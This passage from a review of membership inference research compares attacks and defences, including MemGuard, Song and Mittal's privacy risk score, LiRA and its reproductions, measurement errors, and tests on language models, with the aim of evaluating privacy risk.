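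Song and Mittal attribute the misleading results to attackers who knew too little about the defence. Four of the six attacks, including random guessing, did not account for MemGuard. The fifth rounded the probabilities to one decimal place to remove small changes. The sixth trained its attack network on altered outputs as well as original ones. Song and Mittal say that the attacker in the fifth and sixth tests did not know exactly how the noise was generated, but according to Jia and colleagues, the sixth attacker used MemGuard's own procedure to find the noise.

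In Song and Mittal's version, the attacker applies the whole defence to a shadow model and sets the thresholds on the defended outputs. They recommend testing every defence with this kind of adaptive attack, because the attacker should move last. The principle is sound, but the average accuracies against MemGuard give it little support. Judged by those averages, MemGuard hid nearly everything except whether the prediction was right. On the defended Texas100 model, the adaptive confidence attack reached 74.1% and the modified-entropy attack 74.0%, no better than the correctness attack, which needs no adapting.

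### Whether the weights help

If trained attack networks underestimate black-box leakage, comparing white-box attacks with them exaggerates the benefit of seeing the weights. The gradient-based white-box attack of Nasr and colleagues had beaten their own black-box network by 5 to 7 percentage points on three datasets. When Song and Mittal compared it with their simple attacks, its lead shrank to 0.5 points on Texas100 (68.3% against 67.8%) and 0.6 on CIFAR-100 (74.3% against 73.7%). The lead did not shrink on Purchase100, where the white-box attack reached 73.4%, 5.8 points above the black-box network and 6.3 above the best simple attack.

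Song and Mittal call the white-box advantage limited, which is fair for two of the three datasets. They did not test Leino and Fredrikson's attack, and cite that paper only for the correctness attack. Per-class thresholds might have reduced bayes-wb's lead on MNIST, but Song and Mittal's experiments don't show whether they would have.

The theory available at the time favoured black-box attacks. Sablayrolles and colleagues showed that the loss on a record contains all the evidence about its membership if training ends at weights w with a probability proportional to exp(−L(w)/T), where L is the total loss on the training set and T measures the randomness of training. Under this assumption, adding a record to the training set multiplies the probability of any given weights by exp(−ℓ/T), up to a constant factor, where ℓ is the loss on that record.

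Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, replied that the assumption does not fit stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. It describes an idealized process with vanishingly small steps and specially designed noise, while real training takes large steps on small random batches of data. For this kind of training they derived a different optimal score. Besides the loss, it depends mainly on two quantities:

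- how strongly the record pulls on the weights
- how closely that pull lines up with the pull of the other training records.

Calculating either one requires the record's gradient and the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the final weights. An attacker needs the weights to compute both. The proof assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic near the final weights, that training has settled into a steady state, and that removing one record changes neither the curvature nor the minimum loss.

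Suri and colleagues turned the score into an attack and compared it with LiRA, a black-box attack from 2022 that uses shadow models trained with and without the target record. On a small network trained on 80,000 shopping records, their attack had an AUC of 0.703 and LiRA 0.644. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their attack found 7.5% of members and LiRA found 1.0%. On images, their attack had a slightly higher AUC than LiRA when the model was trained on pictures of clothing (0.594 against 0.578), but a lower one when the model was trained to tell odd digits from even ones (0.542 against 0.568).

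Suri and colleagues' attack is a tool for auditors, because it requires every training record except the one under test. On a smaller version of the shopping data, it found 19.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but only 4.2% when it had 90% of the other records. To check whether knowing these records explained the attack's success, they gave a black-box attack the same knowledge. The black-box attack reached an AUC of 0.737, against 0.791 for theirs, so access to the weights seems to have contributed. However, the main shopping network had only 32 hidden neurons, and computing the Hessian for the attack becomes impractical for large models.

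The two papers are compatible. Suri and colleagues showed that the best possible attack on models trained in the usual way needs the weights, but they say it is unclear how much this attack improves on the best black-box one. Song and Mittal showed that one existing white-box attack gained little on two datasets. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) wrote in *ImpMIA* that white-box attacks still trailed the best black-box ones at low false-positive rates.

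But those black-box attacks rely on shadow models that closely imitate the target, and Golbari and colleagues found that these attacks weaken considerably when the attacker doesn't know how the owner trained the target. Their own white-box attack trains no shadow models. Instead, it tries to reconstruct the target's weights as a weighted sum of gradients from a pool of candidate records and treats records with large coefficients as members. They report that it beats both kinds of attack when the attacker has only the weights and a pool that includes the training set. Access to the weights may therefore matter most to an attacker who knows little else about the training.

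### A risk score for each record

Song and Mittal's privacy risk score is the probability that a record is a member, given the model's output O on it. If π is the share of members among the records the attacker might test, Bayes' rule gives

r = π · P(O | member) / [π · P(O | member) + (1 − π) · P(O | non-member)].

When members and non-members are equally common, π cancels and the score is P(O | member) / [P(O | member) + P(O | non-member)].

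The attacker estimates the two probabilities from a shadow model. An output can contain 100 numbers, but Song and Mittal had on average only 100 records per class on Texas100 and 33 on Location30, too few to estimate how so many numbers vary together. They therefore replaced each output with a single number, its modified prediction entropy, and estimated the distributions separately for each class. Suppose that, within a class, 8% of the shadow model's training records and 2% of its other records fall in a certain range of modified entropy. If members and non-members are equally likely, a record of that class in that range scores 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8. If only one record in ten were a member, the score would be about 0.31.

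To test the score, Song and Mittal grouped records with similar scores and compared the scores with the actual share of members in each group. On Purchase100, the root-mean-square error was 0.05 for the undefended model, 0.09 with adversarial regularization and 0.06 with early stopping. When they treated the output of a neural attack classifier as a probability, the error was about 0.26 for all three models. Training pushes the outputs of such classifiers towards 0 or 1, even when the evidence is weak. The score's error stayed at or below about 0.1 when they varied the target model's architecture.

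A score can pass this test and still be useless to an attacker. If half the records are members, giving every record a score of 0.5 would produce no error. The score is also least reliable at the high values an attacker would most want to use. On the undefended Texas100 model, only 85.4% of records with a score of 1 were members, when all of them should have been. This is probably because each class has few records. If no non-member from the shadow data falls in some range, every record in that range gets a score of 1.

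Even so, the scores show differences that the averages don't. On that Texas100 model, an attacker who accepted only scores of 1 would find 21.2% of members. On the undefended Purchase100 model, no training record scored above 0.8. MemGuard also looks worse by this measure than by its average. On the defended Texas100 model, accepting every score above 0.5 gives 66% precision, the same as the correctness attack. A threshold of 0.8 gives 82.6% precision and still finds 18.7% of members.

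Adversarial regularization lowered the average score on Purchase100 but raised the highest ones. With a threshold of 0.9, an attacker could identify 0.2% of the members at 83.3% precision, while no member scored that high on the undefended model. Song and Mittal conclude that the defence increases the risk for certain members. But the training set had 19,732 records, so 0.2% is about 40 people in one model, and the score was less accurate on that model than on the other two. This result is a good reason to check the whole distribution of scores when testing a defence, but it is weak evidence that adversarial regularization generally increases the risk for a minority of members.

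Much of the variation is between classes. On the undefended Texas100 model, a class's average score had a correlation of 0.94 with its generalization gap. Among classes with at least 100 training records, the five safest had average scores of 0.50 to 0.55, and the five most exposed had average scores of 0.82 to 0.90. These differences between classes may also explain the MemGuard result. In a class where the model correctly classifies nearly all the training records but few new ones, a correct prediction is strong evidence of membership, and MemGuard leaves correct predictions in place.

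Within a class, the score depends only on modified entropy, so two records with the same value get the same score. Suppose two patients had the same procedure, one with a typical history and one with a very unusual one, and a model predicts the procedure confidently for both. Without training on their records, the model would probably have been right about the typical patient and wrong about the unusual one, so the same confidence is weak evidence of membership for the first and strong evidence for the second. Song and Mittal measured this kind of difference by removing individual records from the training set and retraining the model. Records with high scores tended to have more influence on the model's predictions about them, but the score does not use that influence.

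## From average accuracy to low false-positive rates (2021 to 2026)

Google released the first membership inference tests in TensorFlow Privacy, its library for private machine learning, in June 2020. In *Introducing a New Privacy Testing Library in TensorFlow*, Song and Marn (2020) said the tests are easy to run because they need no retraining, and reported that a model's vulnerability score often fell when developers stopped training early. Google's Shuang Song is a different person from Liwei Song, Mittal's co-author. Song and Marn don't mention Song and Mittal's work, so the evidence that Google adopted it comes from Song and Mittal themselves.

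Carlini, Chien and colleagues wrote in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that most production privacy analysis was based on libraries of this kind. They cite Song and Marn's announcement, which mentions only internal use at Google. Shuang Song co-wrote both documents, so the claim may rest on inside knowledge, but neither gives figures. If the claim is right, many developers were relying on attacks that Carlini and colleagues then showed were nearly useless for identifying anyone with confidence.

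### Two attacks with the same accuracy

Suppose attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, since 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005. But attack A reveals with certainty whether one user in a thousand was in the training data, while attack B is useless against any particular person.

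Carlini and colleagues tested the loss comparison of Yeom and colleagues against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy. The attack was right 60% of the time, but at any false-positive rate below 20%, it found no more members than random guessing would. Only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. A high loss is good evidence that an image was not in the training set, but a low loss may only mean that the image is easy to classify.

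Carlini et al. (2022) recommend fixing a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and reporting the share of members that an attack finds at that rate. They prefer this measure to precision because it doesn't depend on how common members are among the examples tested.

Carlini and colleagues list Leino and Fredrikson, Song and Mittal, and *ML-Doctor*, a broader assessment of inference attacks presented at USENIX Security in 2022, among the many papers that relied on average measures. This is a little harsh on Leino and Fredrikson, whose percentile calibration already aimed at a fixed false-positive rate, although their strictest setting, about 1%, was ten times looser than 0.1%. Their attacker also set the threshold without knowing the target's members, whereas Carlini and colleagues chose each threshold from the attack's results on the target, using the true membership labels.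 Using those labels is a fair way to compare attacks, but a real attacker wouldn't have them.

### How LiRA works

The loss comparison fails because it applies the same threshold to every record. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) instead estimates how confident a model would be about each record with and without training on it.

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of a pool of data, so that each record is in the training sets of half of them. Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256.
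2. For the record under test, the attacker takes the probability p that each shadow model gives the true class and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve, which the raw probabilities and losses do not.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from models trained with the record (mean μ_in, variance σ²_in) and another to the values from models trained without it (μ_out, σ²_out).
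4. The attacker queries the target, converts its probability to a value φ in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at φ by the height of the second:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out).

5. If Λ is above a threshold, the attacker calls the record a member.

Λ can differ greatly between the typical and the unusual patient whom Song and Mittal's risk score could not tell apart, even if the target gives the right answer for both with a probability of 0.95 (about 3 on the converted scale). For the typical patient, models average 3 without the record and 4 with it. If all the variances are 1, Λ is about 0.6, which is slight evidence against membership. For the unusual patient, models average −2 without the record (a probability of 0.12) and 3 with it, so Λ is about 270,000.

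By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood ratio gives the best possible test at any chosen false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates that test, since it reduces each model to one number and assumes those numbers follow bell curves. The assumption is useful because 128 models trained without a record are too few to directly measure events that happen once in a thousand times, so LiRA uses the fitted curve to extrapolate to them.

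Sablayrolles and colleagues had already used a separate loss threshold for each record in 2019, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% their attack found 1.7% of CIFAR-10 members. Converting the probabilities and fitting bell curves raised this to 5.6%. Querying the target with mirrored and shifted copies of each image, like those used in its training, raised it to 8.4%. An "offline" version of LiRA, which needs less computation, found 7.1%. It uses only models trained without the record, so the attacker can prepare them before choosing which records to test.

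### Re-testing the older attacks

Carlini and colleagues ran eight earlier attacks under the same conditions as LiRA. The table shows the percentage of members that four of these attacks found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 members found | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues (loss) | 59.4 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
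| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6 | 0.3 | 74.5 | 1.6 |
| Song and Mittal | 59.5 | 0.1 | 77.3 | 1.4 |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3 | 1.7 | 69.1 | 7.4 |
| LiRA | 63.8 | 8.4 | 82.6 | 27.6 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Song and Mittal's attack did no better on CIFAR-10 than random guessing, which would find 0.1% of members. The attack of Sablayrolles and colleagues was the least accurate of the five on average, but it found 17 times as many CIFAR-10 members as Song and Mittal's, so ranking attacks by accuracy had favoured some that found fewer members at this rate.

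Leino and Fredrikson's attacks were not in the comparison, so their rank by this measure is unknown. Carlini and colleagues tried one white-box signal, the size of the gradient. It improved the AUC but did not identify more members at low false-positive rates. That result is weak evidence about attacks that compare weights with a proxy model, and Suri and colleagues later beat LiRA at a 0.1% false-positive rate on a small network with a different white-box attack.

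Class-specific thresholds had raised the accuracy of Song and Mittal's attack on Texas100 by about three points. On CIFAR, they raised the AUC by 2% but did not improve accuracy or detection at low false-positive rates. A likely reason, which neither team tested, is that classes differ more in Texas100. Its most exposed classes had far larger generalization gaps than its safest ones, and some had few records, whereas every CIFAR class has the same number of images. Separate thresholds can correct for differences between classes, but not for differences within a class, such as between an easy picture of a dog and a hard one.

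Leakage was also less closely tied to the generalization gap under the new measure. At the same false-positive rate, LiRA found 100 times as many members in one CIFAR-10 model as in another with an identical gap. More accurate models also tended to leak more.

Earlier researchers had shown only that defences such as MemGuard and adversarial regularization failed on average, so Carlini and colleagues left open whether these defences might stop an attack at low false-positive rates. Song and Mittal's most worrying result for MemGuard, an attack that found 18.7% of members with 82.6% precision, corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 4%. In a preliminary test of differential privacy, very small amounts of noise reduced LiRA to chance, even though the resulting ε was too large to give a meaningful guarantee. The best model trained with noise had a test accuracy of 77.1%, against 84.0% for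 the best model without it.

### When members are rare

A false-positive rate of 4% is far too high if most of the attacker's candidates are non-members. On Song and Mittal's undefended Texas100 model, an attacker who accepts only risk scores of 1 finds 21.2% of members with 85.4% precision when half the candidates are members. The false-positive rate is therefore 0.212 × 0.146 / 0.854, or about 3.6%.

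Now suppose only 100 of 10,000 candidates are members. The attacker correctly flags about 21 of them and wrongly flags about 359 of the 9,900 non-members, so precision falls to about 5.6%. Song and Mittal's formula includes the share of members, π, but this doesn't help here because a score of exactly 1 stays 1 for any π.

LiRA found 33.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% on a model that Carlini and colleagues trained on the Texas hospital data. If 1% of candidates were members, its precision would be about 77%. The target models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison of the attacks, and Carlini and colleagues consider the dataset too simple to support general conclusions. On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 8.4% of members at the same false-positive rate, which would give a precision of about 46% with the same share of members.

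Most published attacks fail a much milder test. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) recalculated precision assuming that 10% of candidates were members. Precision remained high in only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset.

### LiRA against better-trained models

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that LiRA's original results were too favourable to the attacker, partly because the target models were far more confident about images they had trained on than about new ones, a difference LiRA exploits. In their reproduction of the original CIFAR-10 setup, the model correctly classified 99.9% of training images and 93.6% of new ones, a modest gap, but its average loss was 71 times higher on the new images.

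They trained further models with stronger regularization and more varied alterations of the training images. A third group of models started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection. They also required the attacker to set thresholds using only the shadow models.

All figures in the table are percentages. The share of members found is measured at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with the threshold still set on the target. The precision figures use thresholds set on the shadow models to aim for a stricter false-positive rate of 0.001%.

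| Target model | Test accuracy | Members found | Precision, 10% membership | Precision, 1% membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original training | 93.6 | 10.3 | 99.5 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10, stronger regularization | 94.1 | 2.7 | 90.9 | 66.5 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 97.0 | 0.5 | 70.8 | 49.1 |
| CIFAR-100, original training | 69.3 | 15.8 | 99.5 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-100, stronger regularization | 68.2 | 3.1 | 93.7 | 70.4 |
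| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 83.6 | 2.4 | 89.5 | 64.6 |

Better training cut leakage sharply with almost no loss of accuracy, and pretraining also improved accuracy. This fits Song and Mittal's advice to compare any defence with ordinary precautions against overfitting.

The drop in precision is less clear-cut. On the regularized CIFAR-10 models, thresholds meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.001% gave 0.033% on average, but the standard deviation across targets was 0.466 points, so a few models must have produced most of the errors. An attacker could also use a version of LiRA that assumes the same variances for every record. On those models, it kept a precision of 80.1% when 1% of records were members, though it found only 0.6% of the members.

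Jebreel and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different random seeds. At the 0.001% setting, LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. For any two runs, about half of the images flagged in either were flagged in both. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) warns that different runs of the same attack can identify different records as members, so a single run may give an unreliable estimate of the risk.

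This instability is a serious problem for an owner who wants to find and protect the most exposed records. It is less reassuring for the people in the data, since an attacker needs to succeed against only the model the owner released. Rankings were more stable when they ordered the images by how strongly LiRA separated models trained with and without them, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. Jebreel and colleagues suggest that owners use LiRA to rank records by risk and treat a broad group at the top as vulnerable.

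### Errors in the measurement

In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) found two statistical errors in the usual way of running these tests. The first arises because researchers draw all the training sets from one limited pool. If each set contains half the pool, any two sets share many records, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. Their confidence values then vary too little, which makes the distributions for members and non-members look further apart than they are.

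For a training set of N records from a pool of N₊, sampling theory says that the variance shrinks by a factor of about f = 1 − N/N₊. With bell curves, the AUC of a simple threshold test is

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Drawing half the pool gives f = 0.5, which multiplies the quantity inside Φ by √2, or about 1.41. A true AUC of 0.70 would appear as about 0.77.

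Jälkö and colleagues confirmed the direction of the error on census data and medical images by keeping the training set the same size and shrinking the pool. Dividing the measured variances by f and adjusting the test scores to match removed most of the error on the medical images. On the census data, the same correction tended to overcorrect when the training set was a large share of the pool, probably because some of the variance comes from randomness in training and doesn't depend on the pool. Another version estimates the two sources of variance separately but takes more computation.

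The second error comes from applying one threshold to the scores of many records. An overall false-positive rate of 0.1% is an average, and the rate for one person's record may be much higher than for another's. Jälkö and colleagues correct this by measuring each score in standard deviations from that record's own non-member average. Pooling uncorrected scores overstated the average risk in all their settings. Corrected scores from 64 shadow models gave nearly the same answer as a record-by-record calculation with 4,096.

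Even a correctly measured average can hide the people most at risk. Jälkö and colleagues recount a result from *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024), in which an attack could detect one record 99.9% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the average detection rate over all records was 4%. A milder form of Carlini and colleagues' objection to accuracy therefore applies to the low false-positive standard.

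Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Privacy Risks from Medical AI*, found the same pattern in medical data. Attacks could be almost perfect against individual patients even when the overall result was close to guessing. Larger models exposed more patients in this way, and the risk was disproportionately high for underrepresented groups, defined for example by disease, race or insurance. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026) reported that the researchers want developers to assess the risk to each patient before releasing a model. Song and Mittal's risk score had the same purpose.

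### Language models

LiRA takes a lot of compute to run on language models because the attacker has to train many of them. Researchers therefore mostly used weaker attacks, and some reported AUCs of around 0.8. But they often took non-members from text published after the model's training data ended, so an attack could succeed by telling newer text from older. In controlled tests, these attacks often did only slightly better than guessing.

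Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether earlier attacks had done poorly because they were weak or because language models leak little about membership. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. In their main experiment, each model processed its training text once, as is common in large training runs, and larger models received proportionally more text.

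Across the model sizes tested, LiRA always beat guessing, but its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model had an AUC of only 0.553. When Hayes and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, the larger ones leaked more, so the largest model's low AUC doesn't show that large models are safer. Repetition also increased leakage. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the text, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

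Decisions about single records were unstable here too. LiRA had a close to 50% chance of correctly identifying many training records, and that chance varied enough that a different random seed or target model could reverse the answer. Longer records and those the model processed late in training were easier to identify.

The strongest guesses were also much less reliable than on images. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA most strongly identified as training data for one 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Half of the records in that test were members. If only 1% had been, the same evidence would give a precision of about 2.4%.

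Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in this setting. That is reasonable as a practical guide, but LiRA isn't provably the best attack, and their largest model is small by commercial standards. They also tested whether an attacker could extract the 713 correctly identified records. They gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each record and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the easiest record, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.
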